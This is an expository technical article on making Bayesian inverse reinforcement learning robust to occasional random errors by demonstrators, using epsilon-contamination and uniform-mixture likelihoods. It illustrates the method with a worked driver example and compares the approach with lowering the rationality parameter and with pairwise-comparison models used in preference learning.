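# Epsilon-contamination and uniform-mixture likelihoods for robust Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

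## Inferring rewards from choices, and what one bad choice does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. For example, an engineer who wants a vehicle to drive well, but cannot write down a reward function for good driving, can record a good driver's choices and estimate from them what the driver cares about. Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every candidate reward function. It requires a model of how people err, since nobody acts perfectly, and the usual model treats an error that gives up a lot of reward as almost impossible. When such an error occurs, it can overturn a conclusion that dozens of good choices supported. One remedy from robust statistics is to add to the usual model a small probability that the person chose at random.

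### States, actions and values

Researchers usually pose the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, such as a position on a road map. An agent takes one of a finite set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. IRL infers the reward function from given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function.

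The demonstrator is the person or agent whose choices are observed. The action value Q(s, a) links rewards to choices. It is the expected future reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Action values depend on the reward function, so each hypothesis about the reward has its own set. Under a given hypothesis, an action's value gap is the value of the best action minus the value of that action. An action with a gap of zero is optimal, and one with a large gap gives up a lot of expected reward.

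### From choices to a posterior

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its Bayesian form. Their reason was that behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. In a small example of theirs with four states, a high reward at any one of three states would explain the same policy, so an algorithm that returns a single answer hides real uncertainty. They therefore start from a prior P(R) over reward functions and update it on the observed choices D by Bayes' theorem:

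P(R | D) is proportional to P(D | R) × P(R)

The prior represents what the analyst knows about the rewards beforehand. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the analyst knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have rewards near zero, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the range when a few goal states probably have most of the reward.

The other factor, P(D | R), is the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices if R were the true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator tries to maximise total reward, and that the demonstrator follows a policy that does not change over time or in response to earlier steps. The second assumption makes the choices independent once R is fixed, so the likelihood of a whole record is the product of the likelihoods of its single choices. One choice with a likelihood close to zero therefore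 brings the likelihood of the whole record close to zero.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly in realistic problems, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which needs only the ratio of the posterior at two reward functions. Most of the computation goes into finding the action values. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the original algorithm may have to solve a full planning problem for each candidate reward, thousands of times over. They also observe that the framework works with any model of the demonstrator, since changing the model changes only the likelihood. An analyst can therefore treat errors differently while keeping the same prior and general method of inference.

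### The Boltzmann likelihood

The usual likelihood is the Boltzmann likelihood, also known as the softmax. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its action value times a constant:

P(a | s, R) = exp(beta × Q(s, a)) / [sum over all actions b of exp(beta × Q(s, b))]

The rationality parameter, beta, sets how sharply the likelihood favours better actions. Ramachandran and Amir write it as alpha and describe it as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. At beta = 0, every action is equally likely. As beta grows, the probability concentrates on the best action. Only the product of beta and the action values enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling beta. For this reason, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, estimating beta from choices requires a calibration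 task in which the reward is known.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy. Among all distributions over choices that reach a given satisfactory level of expected reward, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no further assumptions. The derivation fixes how much reward the demonstrator loses on average, but not whether that loss comes from many small errors or one large one. The maximum-entropy distribution makes small errors common and large ones exceedingly rare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions a further justification, that deliberation uses energy, but says this is not the only plausible model of noisy choice. Economists and market researchers often use random-utility models instead, in which people maximise a randomly disturbed version of their utility.

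The Boltzmann form with a single fixed beta remains the default in practice. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that most earlier work either left beta out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or chose a value by rule of thumb. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, still describe a constant beta as standard for training language models on human preferences.

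### Why a costly error weighs so much

Write G(a) for the value gap of action a. Dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by the term for the best action, and then taking logarithms, gives

log P(a | s, R) = −beta × G(a) − log[sum over all actions b of exp(−beta × G(b))]

The best action contributes exactly 1 to the sum, and every other action contributes between 0 and 1. With K actions, the sum therefore lies between 1 and K, and its logarithm between 0 and log K, which is about 0.69 for two actions. The first term has no such limit, so once the gap is large, the log-probability of a bad action falls almost exactly in proportion to beta times the gap. The upper bound on this probability matters most for inference. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most exp(−beta × gap). They conclude that a learner with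 too high a beta becomes overconfident and may fit the reward to the demonstrator's mistakes.

The evidence from a good choice is bounded. Suppose that two hypotheses agree on which action is best and the demonstrator takes it. Both hypotheses give that action a probability between 1/K and 1, so the choice can shift the odds between them by at most a factor of K, and usually by much less. A bad choice can shift the odds by an arbitrarily large factor if one of the hypotheses makes the gap between the best action and the chosen one large enough.

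### A driver, a detour and a muddy track

A driver comes to the same fork 30 times and chooses each time between a detour and a muddy track. Two hypotheses about the driver's reward function have equal prior probability, and beta is 1. Under hypothesis A, mud is very bad, and the track's value is 8 lower than the detour's. Under hypothesis B, mud is moderately bad, and the track's value is 2 lower.

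The hypotheses agree that the detour is better and differ only in how much better, which matters when conditions change. If roadworks lower the detour's reward by 3 units, a vehicle that plans with A still takes it (the gap is now 5), while a vehicle that plans with B drives into the mud.

With two actions, the Boltzmann formula reduces to a logistic function of the gap. The probability of the detour is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), and the probability of the track is 1 / (1 + exp(gap)).

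| Observation | Probability under A (gap 8) | Probability under B (gap 2) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detour | 0.99966 | 0.88080 | 1.135 to 1 for A |
| 29 detours | 0.99032 | 0.02520 | 39.3 to 1 for A |
| One crossing of the mud | 0.000335 | 0.11920 | 355 to 1 for B |
| 29 detours and one crossing | 0.000332 | 0.00300 | 9.0 to 1 for B |

Each detour is 1.135 times as probable under A as under B, so 29 detours favour A by about 39 to 1 and bring its probability to 97.5 per cent. On the remaining occasion the driver takes the track. This happens about one time in eight under B and about one time in 3,000 under A, a ratio of 355 to 1 in favour of B. Dividing 355 by 39.3 leaves odds of about 9 to 1 for B, and the probability of A drops to 10 per cent. In logarithms, each detour adds 0.1266 for A and taking the track adds 5.87 for B, so taking the track once cancels the evidence of about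 46 detours. The order of events makes no difference, since the likelihood is a product.

Bayes' theorem is applied correctly here, and the switch would be right if drivers erred at the rates that the Boltzmann formula implies, because a crossing would then be 355 times more probable from a type B driver than from a type A driver. But the record fits neither hypothesis well. In 30 trips a type B driver should cross the mud between three and four times on average, and a type A driver practically never. The probability of exactly one crossing is about 9 per cent under B and 1 per cent under A, so B wins despite fitting the record poorly. Most people would think of another explanation, that the driver strongly dislikes mud and missed the turn once. No reward function in the comparison can express this, because the Boltzmann likelihood makes the frequency of an error depend on how much reward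 it loses.

The more a driver hates mud, the more a single crossing hides that dislike. Suppose that hypothesis A puts the gap at 16 and everything else stays the same. The 29 detours still favour A by only about 40 to 1, since a detour was already nearly certain under A. Adding the single crossing changes the overall odds to roughly 27,000 to 1 for B.

### Turning beta down

The obvious response is to assume a less rational driver, which means a lower beta. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when there is no good estimate of beta, because they found that setting it too low did less harm than setting it too high. In simulated gridworlds, they also compared a beta fitted to calibration data with the default of 1. The fitted value led to much better reward estimates when the simulated person acted very noisily.

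Lowering beta helps in the mud example, but only if the gap is not too large. At beta = 0.5, a type A driver would cross the mud about once in 56 trips, and the full record of 29 detours and one crossing favours A by about 350 to 1. If the gap under A is 24, the same record at beta = 0.5 favours B again, by about 5 to 1. Halving beta halves the rate at which the log-probability of a crossing falls as the gap grows, but the probability can still get arbitrarily close to zero. A lower beta also makes the model predict more mistakes in every other choice. Where one road is better than another by a gap of 1, the predicted probability that the driver picks it drops from 73 to 62 per cent, although nothing in the record suggests carelessness over ordinary choices.

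A single beta has to describe two kinds of behaviour. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, use the term sparse noise for data in which most demonstrations are near-optimal and a few are badly off. In their taxi-routing example, most drivers know the roads and take efficient routes, but a few are new to the job, and a few take longer routes on purpose to raise the fare. A beta high enough to fit the majority gives the exceptions almost no probability, so the estimated road costs shift to make them more likely.

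Bayesian IRL has a reputation for coping with imperfect demonstrators, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists this as an advantage. The claim holds for the kind of error that the Boltzmann formula describes. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two kinds of simulated demonstrator: a learner stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and a planner that looked slightly less far ahead than it should. Both fall somewhat short most of the time, rather than acting well and blundering once. The method's assumptions exclude an "epsilon-greedy" demonstrator, which usually takes the action it rates best but takes a random one with a small probability epsilon.

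### Huber's contamination model

Statisticians met the same difficulty in a simpler setting. If nine instruments read 5 and a clerk enters the tenth reading as 500, the mean of the ten is 54.5, and a larger error would move it further. The mean is the best estimate when errors follow a normal distribution, but that distribution makes an error of 495 almost impossible, so the estimate shifts a long way to reduce the error. In 1964 Peter Huber studied how to estimate the centre of a distribution when the normal model is only approximately right. He supposed that each observation comes from the normal distribution with probability 1 − epsilon and from some unknown distribution with probability epsilon. He derived an estimator that treats ordinary observations much as the mean does but limits the influence of distant ones.

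The general version, known as Huber contamination, replaces the normal distribution with any model P. Bhatia, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Robustness*, write it as

z ~ (1 − epsilon) × P + epsilon × Q

where z is an observation and Q is arbitrary, so that it may even be the work of an adversary. They apply it to Bayesian inference, where the aim is to recover the posterior that the uncontaminated observations alone would have given.

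The model suits the driver at the fork because it separates how often a blunder happens from how much reward it loses, which the Boltzmann likelihood links. The analyst can also keep the Boltzmann likelihood as P for the great majority of choices, without having to model what went wrong in the rest.

The likelihood cannot be computed until Q is specified. The simplest option is to make Q uniform over the available actions, as *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) does for noisy execution logs.

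## Writing the mixture likelihood

The uniform-mixture likelihood gives every action a small probability that does not depend on the reward function. With K available actions and a random-choice rate epsilon, it is

P(a | s, R) = (1 − epsilon) × P_rational(a | s, R) + epsilon / K

where P_rational is usually the Boltzmann probability. The formula describes a hidden switch. Before each choice a biased coin comes up "random" with probability epsilon, and the demonstrator then picks one of the K actions blindly. Otherwise the demonstrator chooses by the rational model. The analyst sees the action but not the coin, and so adds up the two ways in which the action could have come about.

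Different accounts of human error lead to this formula. In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, the coin is flipped before any thinking, so on random trials the participants never work out the best answer, perhaps because they are tired or inattentive. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* also considers people who decide correctly but whose hand slips on a small fraction of trials. As long as the random action does not depend on what the person wanted, each action has the same probability under both accounts, so the analyst does not have to choose between them.

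For the driver at the fork, take beta = 1 and epsilon = 0.05. Under hypothesis A, the probability of crossing the mud rises from 0.03 per cent with the Boltzmann likelihood alone to 2.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the random component. Under hypothesis B, it rises only from 11.9 to 13.8 per cent. The crossing therefore favours B by 5.5 to 1 instead of 355 to 1. The 29 detours still favour A by about 36 to 1, so the whole record favours A by 6.5 to 1, which gives A a probability of 87 per cent.

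The change adds almost no computation, since the action values do not change. In code, a log-sum-exp function can add the two terms without rounding errors when the Boltzmann term is tiny. The mixture also works with methods that do not sample. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, uses a plain Boltzmann likelihood averaged over the remaining uncertainty about the action values. Because averaging is linear, an analyst could multiply that averaged likelihood by 1 − epsilon and add epsilon / K without changing the rest of the approximation.

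### The rational component

Instead of the Boltzmann likelihood, P_rational can be a strictly optimal policy that breaks ties uniformly at random. The mixture then describes an epsilon-greedy demonstrator, and it is the limit of the Boltzmann mixture as beta goes to infinity.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses such a model to judge whether an object moving through a grid pursues a goal or only reacts to its surroundings. In this version the suboptimal actions share a total probability of epsilon, whereas the standard version spreads epsilon over all actions. Orseau, McGill and Legg made this change to average over epsilon exactly. With a uniform prior on epsilon, the likelihood of the observed actions depends only on how many were optimal and how many actions tied for best in each state.

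Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the states in which it asks the demonstrator for an action. They give every suboptimal action in a state the same probability, both for simplicity and to make their analysis easier. They could then prove that the probability of settling on the wrong reward function shrinks exponentially with the number of questions, provided that the set of candidate rewards meets certain conditions and the learner does not underestimate the noise.

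Strict optimality makes the probability of an error independent of how much worse the chosen route is, but it also discards most of the information in the driver's record, because it treats a preference of 1 as being as decisive as a preference of 8. On ordinary trips, the detour is the better route under both hypotheses A and B. With epsilon at 0.05, each gives it a probability of 97.5 per cent, so no number of ordinary trips can distinguish them. During the roadworks, the detour is better by 5 under A, but the track is better by 1 under B. If the driver still takes the detour, that choice favours A by 39 to 1 under strict optimality, but by only 3.5 to 1 if the rational component is Boltzmann with beta = 1.

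Under strict optimality, only the ranking of actions matters, so the scale of the rewards drops out and the analyst has no beta to set. This suits problems with expert demonstrators and many different situations, where the points at which choices change reveal the size of a preference. The Boltzmann component is the better default when situations repeat or when the action values are approximate, because a small error in the values shifts Boltzmann probabilities only slightly but can change which action counts as best under strict optimality. The Boltzmann form also makes the model differentiable. For this reason, *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task*, which uses the mixture with four actions, replaces the strict maximum with a softmax at a fixed beta, although it assumes that subjects take the action they perceive as best.

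### The random component

A uniform random component needs no data and contains no information about the reward function R. The second property matters more, because if the component depended on R, the choices attributed to it would again count as evidence about R.

The uniform distribution depends on how the analyst lists the actions. If a vehicle can steer left, steer right or brake, a uniformly random action is braking with probability 1/3. Splitting braking into ten levels raises that probability to 10/12. K should also count only the actions available in the current state, since a driver cannot accidentally turn left where there is no road on the left.

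People's lapses often favor some actions over others. A base-rate policy can describe this by replacing epsilon / K with epsilon × b(a), where b(a) is the fixed probability that an inattentive demonstrator takes action a. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* has a version with two responses, left and right. When the evidence for "left" is overwhelming, the remaining share of "right" responses is epsilon × b(right), and the opposite extreme gives epsilon × b(left). Together, the two error rates determine both epsilon and the bias. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* found that, on human data, drawing lapse responses uniformly over the range of the displayed prior distribution did consistently worse than drawing them from the prior itself.

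A base rate should come from data other than the choices under study. If the analyst takes it from the driver's own record, in which the track appears once in 30 trips, the random component adds only 0.17 percentage points to the probability of a crossing. The crossing then favours B by 58 to 1, and the full record favours B again, by 1.8 to 1. But the driver rarely takes the track because they dislike mud, so the base rate already reflects that dislike. Without separate data, such as responses on trials where nothing was at stake, the uniform distribution is safer.

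Continuous actions have no K to divide by, so the random component has to be a probability density. If a steering angle can lie between −30 and +30 degrees, the uniform density is 1/60 per degree. No uniform density exists over an unbounded range, because any positive constant would integrate to more than 1. Making the range ten times as wide makes the random term ten times smaller at every angle and weakens the protection accordingly, so the limits should come from the machine or the task. Where there are no natural limits, a proper density with long tails can replace the uniform if it falls off more slowly than the rational component.

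Huber allowed the contaminating distribution Q to be any distribution, and the uniform is one choice. Using epsilon / K therefore assumes a specific distribution for the bad data, which real errors will rarely match exactly. Bhatia and colleagues avoid this assumption with an algorithm that samples from the posterior by following the gradient of the log-likelihood. At each step it discards the gradients of outlying data points and averages the rest, so it never needs a formula for Q. However, their guarantee requires a posterior with a single well-behaved peak, and a posterior over reward functions can have several peaks, as in Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example.

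### Contaminated likelihoods and contaminated priors

Much of robust Bayesian statistics applies the same formula to the prior. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) write the prior as (1 − epsilon) times the analyst's specified distribution plus epsilon times a contamination. The contamination may be any distribution, or it may have to satisfy a condition such as having a single peak. Here epsilon measures how wrong the analyst's prior might be. Berger and Berliner ask how much the posterior probability of a given set can vary with the contamination, and how to use the data to select a good prior from the resulting class.

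This protects against a badly chosen prior, but not against a bad observation. In the driver example, contaminating the even prior by 5 per cent lets the prior probability of A lie between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent. The record favoured B by 9 to 1 under the plain Boltzmann likelihood, and it still favours B by between 8 and 10 to 1 across all these priors. The crossing multiplies the odds by 355 whatever the prior. Contaminating the likelihood changes that factor. The prior and the likelihood can both be contaminated in the same model, since a doubtful prior and a careless demonstrator are separate problems.

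### Action, trajectory or demonstrator

The formula above tosses a new coin for every action, and the likelihood of a record is the product of the separate mixtures. The coin can also decide for a whole trajectory, meaning one sequence of states and actions from start to finish. With T actions in the trajectory, the likelihood becomes

(1 − epsilon) × [product of the T rational probabilities] + epsilon / K^T

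If the coin decides once for each demonstrator, the formula stays the same and T counts all of that person's choices.

The unit of the mixture should be the stretch over which an error lasts. A missed turn affects one action, but a driver who sets off for the wrong address may take every turn correctly and still produce a useless trajectory. A rater who clicks through a questionnaire without reading it gives random answers throughout.

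Applying the mixture to too large a unit removes its protection against single slips. If one coin covers all 30 of the driver's trips, the random term is 0.05 / 2^30, or about 5 in 100 billion. The Boltzmann likelihood of the record under A is about 3 in 10,000, so the random term has almost no effect and B is still favored 9 to 1. A larger gap under A does not restore the protection. If the gap were 30, the random term would dominate, but it would also treat the 29 detours as coin tosses, and B would be favored by about 60 million to 1.

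Too small a unit fails in the opposite case. Suppose a second driver chooses a route uniformly at random on every trip, and takes the track 15 times and the detour 15 times. With a coin for each action, this record favours B by about 18 billion to 1, because 15 separate lapses in 30 trips are extremely improbable at a rate of 5 per cent. The same record favours neither hypothesis if there is one coin for each driver. An analyst who expects both kinds of error can nest the switches, with one coin for the driver and, if the driver is attentive, another for each trip.

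Some errors fit neither scheme, because attention comes and goes within a session. *Dynamic noise estimation* simulated 3,000 people who each lapsed into random choice for a single stretch, lasting anywhere from none to all of the experiment's 500 trials. A model of such clustered errors needs to make the chance of a lapse depend on whether the person lapsed on the previous trial, but the coin-per-action formula treats lapses as independent across trials.

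### Pairwise comparisons

Many systems learn rewards from comparisons, in which a person picks one of two options, instead of from demonstrations. The Boltzmann likelihood for such a choice is the Bradley–Terry model, and the random term in the mixture is epsilon / 2.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this form of the mixture in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an influential early paper on training agents from human judgements. They showed raters pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and fitted a reward function to their answers, assuming a 10 per cent chance that the rater responds uniformly at random. They reasoned that raters make mistakes at a constant rate, which does not shrink to zero however large the difference in reward. Under this assumption, a rater picks the better clip at most 95 per cent of the time.

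They list the assumption among several changes that had helped in early experiments. In their published tests, they remove other parts of the method one at a time, such as averaging over several reward models, but never this assumption, so its separate contribution is unknown.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) still uses this form to model a language model's choice between two items. With a fixed probability the choice is a fair coin flip, and otherwise it follows a Bradley–Terry model. The stated reason is that language models treat difficult choices as a toss-up. The formula does not quite match this, because the coin flip is equally likely for easy and difficult pairs. The Bradley–Terry component already puts difficult pairs near 50 per cent, so the coin flip's effect is to add errors on easy pairs.

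Other researchers flip answers instead. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with simulated teachers who make various kinds of error. A teacher first draws a preference from the Boltzmann model and then reverses it with a fixed probability. A flip rate f is the same thing as a random-choice rate of 2f. If p is the rational probability of choosing the first option, flipping gives

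(1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p) = (1 − 2f) × p + f

and the mixture gives (1 − epsilon) × p + epsilon / 2. With epsilon = 2f the two expressions are identical for every p. Half of all random answers happen to agree with the rational one, so it takes twice as many random answers as flips to produce the same number of reversals. With K actions, an error that replaces the intended action with one of the others at random, at rate f, equals a random-choice rate of f × K / (K − 1).

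The equivalence holds only up to f = 1/2, where epsilon reaches 1. A higher flip rate means the person chooses the worse option more often than the better one, which a uniform mixture can't express. Orseau and colleagues use a version of epsilon-greedy that can. With two actions and a uniform prior on their epsilon, 29 crossings and one detour would support "the detour is best" as strongly as 29 detours and one crossing. Their experiments had four actions, which breaks this symmetry.

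Published error rates therefore need converting before anyone compares them or copies them into a model.

| Source | Quantity stated | Equivalent random-choice rate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 10% chance of a uniformly random answer | 0.10 |
| Lee and colleagues, "Mistake" teacher | 10% chance of a reversed answer | 0.20 |
| Orseau and colleagues | Total probability e of the suboptimal actions, with m of K actions optimal | e × K / (K − m) |
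| *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* | Probability e of an optimal choice, random otherwise | 1 − e |

Lee and colleagues found that two leading algorithms, both of which fitted a plain Bradley–Terry model with no random component, often did poorly with the "Mistake" teacher. Label smoothing, a common remedy that replaces a label of 1 with something like 0.95, did not help. That result does not count against the mixture, which looks similar to label smoothing but treats large errors differently. As the difference in reward grows, the mixture's penalty for contradicting a label levels off, while the penalty under label smoothing keeps growing almost in proportion to the difference.

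### Why a lower beta is no substitute

A lower beta has the two drawbacks already seen with the driver: it protects only up to a certain gap, and it predicts more mistakes in ordinary choices. The mixture avoids the first and nearly avoids the second. To match the mixture's 2.5 per cent for a crossing with a gap of 8, beta has to satisfy

1 / (1 + exp(8 × beta)) = 0.025

which gives beta = log(39) / 8, or about 0.46. The table compares the probability of choosing the worse of two options under three models.

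| Value gap | Boltzmann, beta = 1 | Boltzmann, beta = 0.46 | Mixture, beta = 1, epsilon = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 38.7% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 28.6% | 13.8% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 24 | about 4 in 100 billion | 0.002% | 2.5% |

By construction, the lower beta and the mixture give the same predicted accuracy at a gap of 8. At a gap of 1, the lower beta gives about 61 per cent and the mixture about 72 per cent, close to the original model's 73 per cent.

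The lower accuracy at small gaps makes each ordinary choice less informative. Fisher information measures how much information an observation provides about a quantity, here the value gap. For one choice at a gap of 1, it is about 0.20 under the original model, 0.17 under the mixture and 0.05 with the lower beta. To estimate the gap equally well, an analyst who lowers beta needs about three and a half times as many of these choices as one who uses the mixture.

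The extra parameter does not always improve the fit. *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* added a random term of epsilon / 2 to a softmax model of people's choices between two options. Estimated predictive accuracy worsened by 31 points, with a standard error of 43, and the study kept the simpler model. Beta and epsilon both describe noise, and this model already divided beta into seven components, which left little for epsilon to explain. The effects of the two parameters are also hard to tell apart unless some choices have large gaps. At gaps of 1 and 2, a plain Boltzmann model with beta at about 0.93 stays within half a percentage point of the mixture in the table.

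## How far one choice can move the posterior

Under the plain Boltzmann likelihood, the driver's single crossing of the mud multiplied the odds by 355, and a larger gap would have increased this factor further. Under the uniform-mixture likelihood, the factor has an upper bound, which the analyst can calculate before seeing any data.

### The odds bound

The random component adds epsilon / K to the probability of every action, so no reward function can give a choice a probability below epsilon / K. The rational component adds at most 1 − epsilon. The ratio between the probabilities of one choice under two reward functions therefore cannot exceed

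(1 − epsilon + epsilon / K) / (epsilon / K) = 1 + K × (1 − epsilon) / epsilon

With two actions and epsilon at 0.05, the limit is 39.

| Random-choice rate | 2 actions | 4 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 199 | 397 | 991 |
| 0.05 | 39 | 77 | 191 |
| 0.10 | 19 | 37 | 91 |
| 0.20 | 9 | 17 | 41 |

Neither beta nor the value gap appears in the formula. The limit rises with the number of actions because a random choice is less likely to be any particular action when there are more of them.

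The same limit holds for any conclusion about the reward, such as "mud costs this driver more than 5", because the probability of a choice averaged over many reward functions still lies between the two extremes. A conclusion with a probability of 97.5 per cent has odds of 39 to 1, so one further choice between two actions cannot bring it below 50 per cent, or bring a conclusion at 99 per cent below about 72 per cent. The limit applies even when the driver has a good reason for the choice.

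Few choices come near the ceiling, because a choice reaches it only if it is almost certain under one hypothesis and almost impossible under the other. Hypotheses A and B both rank the detour above crossing, and the Boltzmann formula never gives the worse of two actions a probability above one half. This alone lowers the maximum factor for a crossing from 39 to 20. The actual factor is 5.5, because a crossing is unusual under B as well.

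*A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) addresses the same weakness in tests between two hypotheses. Such a test multiplies one probability ratio per observation, so a single ratio near zero or infinity can decide the result. Huber replaced every ratio outside two fixed limits with the nearer limit and proved that the resulting test has the best worst-case performance when the true distribution is close to one of the two hypotheses.

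The mixture also limits the ratio, but gradually. If the analyst capped the driver's ratios at 39, the crossing would favour B by 39 to 1 and cancel the 29 detours almost exactly. The mixture adds 0.025 to the probability of a crossing under both hypotheses, which lowers the ratio well before it reaches 39. The mixture also works for any number of hypotheses, whereas capped ratios can be inconsistent. If A beats B by 39 to 1 and B beats C by 39 to 1, A should beat C by 1,521 to 1, but the cap allows only 39 to 1. The mixture gives each reward function its own likelihood, so the ratios are always consistent.

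Limiting how far one choice can move the posterior also helps protect privacy. *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (2013) shows that when small changes in the data can cause only small changes in the posterior, an analyst can publish random draws from it without revealing much about any one record. For the driver, swapping one choice for the other changes the posterior density of any reward function by at most a factor of 39 squared, or 1,521. This privacy guarantee is weak, but the plain Boltzmann likelihood gives none unless the prior limits the size of the rewards.

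### The rational-component weight

The odds bound limits the total effect of a choice. The gradient of the log-likelihood describes how strongly the choice pulls on the reward estimate at a given point. Let theta be the parameters of the reward function and write P for the Boltzmann probability of the observed action. Differentiating the logarithm of the mixture gives

gradient of log[(1 − epsilon) × P + epsilon / K] = w × gradient of log P

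where

w = (1 − epsilon) × P / [(1 − epsilon) × P + epsilon / K]

By Bayes' theorem, the factor w, called the rational-component weight, is the posterior probability that the choice came from the rational component, given the reward function under consideration. The mixture's gradient is the ordinary Boltzmann gradient multiplied by w, so a program that already computes Boltzmann gradients needs only this one extra factor.

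The weight falls below one half when P is less than epsilon / [K × (1 − epsilon)]. With two actions, epsilon at 0.05 and beta at 1, this happens once the gap exceeds ln 37, or about 3.6. The table shows the effect of one bad choice as its gap grows. The pull is the size of the gradient with respect to the gap, which measures how strongly the choice pushes the posterior toward a smaller gap.

| Value gap of the chosen action | Log-likelihood, Boltzmann | Log-likelihood, mixture | Weight w | Pull, Boltzmann | Pull, mixture |
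|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 | −1.31 | −1.27 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −2.13 | −1.98 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 3.6 | −3.63 | −2.99 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 8 | −8.00 | −3.68 | 0.013 | 1.00 | 0.013 |
| 16 | −16.00 | −3.69 | 0.000004 | 1.00 | 0.000004 |

Under the mixture, the pull rises to a maximum of 0.72 at a gap of about 1.8, then shrinks towards zero. Statisticians call this kind of influence redescending. A slightly bad choice keeps almost all of its influence, while a disastrous one has very little. At a gap of 8, nearly all of the probability of the crossing comes from the random component, so changing the estimate slightly barely affects that probability.

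The weight of the crossing depends on the hypothesis. It is 0.013 under A and 0.82 under B, so the crossing is probably a slip if the driver hates mud and probably deliberate if the driver only dislikes it. The analyst doesn't have to label the crossing as an error beforehand. Averaging the weight over the posterior gives an overall probability that the choice was deliberate.

### What the Boltzmann likelihood already bounds

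The Boltzmann pull also has a limit. In the table it levels off at 1, the value of beta. Huber's estimator of the centre has a similar property. It minimises a loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so the derivative of the loss, called the score, stops growing beyond a threshold.

A bounded score is enough to satisfy one common definition of robustness. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*, study posteriors that use a general loss function in place of the negative log-likelihood. They measure how quickly the posterior density changes when a tiny share of the data moves to an arbitrary point, and prove that this rate stays bounded if the score is bounded and the prior meets certain conditions. If the penalty for mud is the analyst's only unknown, the amount of mud at any fork is bounded, and the prior has a finite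 mean, then the theorem covers the plain Boltzmann posterior, even though a single crossing overturned it.

The definition is too weak for this purpose. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, stress that it concerns only the first-order effect of a vanishingly small contamination, whereas one crossing in 30 trips is 3.3 per cent of the record. A constant pull of 1 also adds up over a wide range of gaps. Moving from a gap of 2 to a gap of 8 lowers the Boltzmann log-likelihood by 5.9, and moving from 8 to 16 lowers it by another 8. The same two moves lower the mixture log-likelihood by 1.7 and 0.01.

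The limit on the Boltzmann pull also applies only to the gap, not to the reward parameters that determine it. Suppose the value gap is a penalty theta per metre of mud, multiplied by the length of the muddy stretch. At theta = 1, crossing 8 metres pulls on theta with a strength of about 8, and crossing 80 metres with a strength of about 80. In regression, a data point with extreme inputs is called a leverage point, and its inputs can give it a large influence even when the effect of its error is capped. High-stakes states act like leverage points in IRL because small changes in the reward parameters cause large changes in the gap there.

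The mixture removes this leverage when the hypothesis implies that the choice was much worse than the alternative. At theta = 1, the pull of the 8-metre crossing drops to 0.1 and that of the 80-metre crossing practically to zero. Leverage remains when the options are nearly equal. At theta = 0.02, the gap for the 80-metre crossing is only 1.6, and its pull is still nearly 58. But the steep part of the curve is now short, and the crossing cannot change the log-likelihood by more than ln 39, or 3.66, over the whole range of theta.

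### Errors that all point the same way

When errors tend to fall on one side, outliers cause lasting bias if their influence doesn't fade with distance. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, compared Huber's estimator with Tukey's, in which the influence of distant measurements falls to zero, when a fixed share of the measurements is bad. If the bad measurements all lie on one side, Huber's estimate stays biased however many measurements there are. Tukey's converges to the right value if the bad measurements lie far from the good ones and enough of the data is good.

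When the detour is better, random choices can only add crossings, which make the driver look less averse to mud. Suppose the true gap is 8 and the driver chooses at random on 5 per cent of trips, so that the long-run share of crossings is 2.53 per cent. Under a plain Boltzmann model with beta = 1, the estimated gap is then 3.65, and more data only increases confidence in this wrong value. If the true gap were 24, the estimate would still be only 3.66, but for a true gap of 2 it would be 1.83, which is close to correct.

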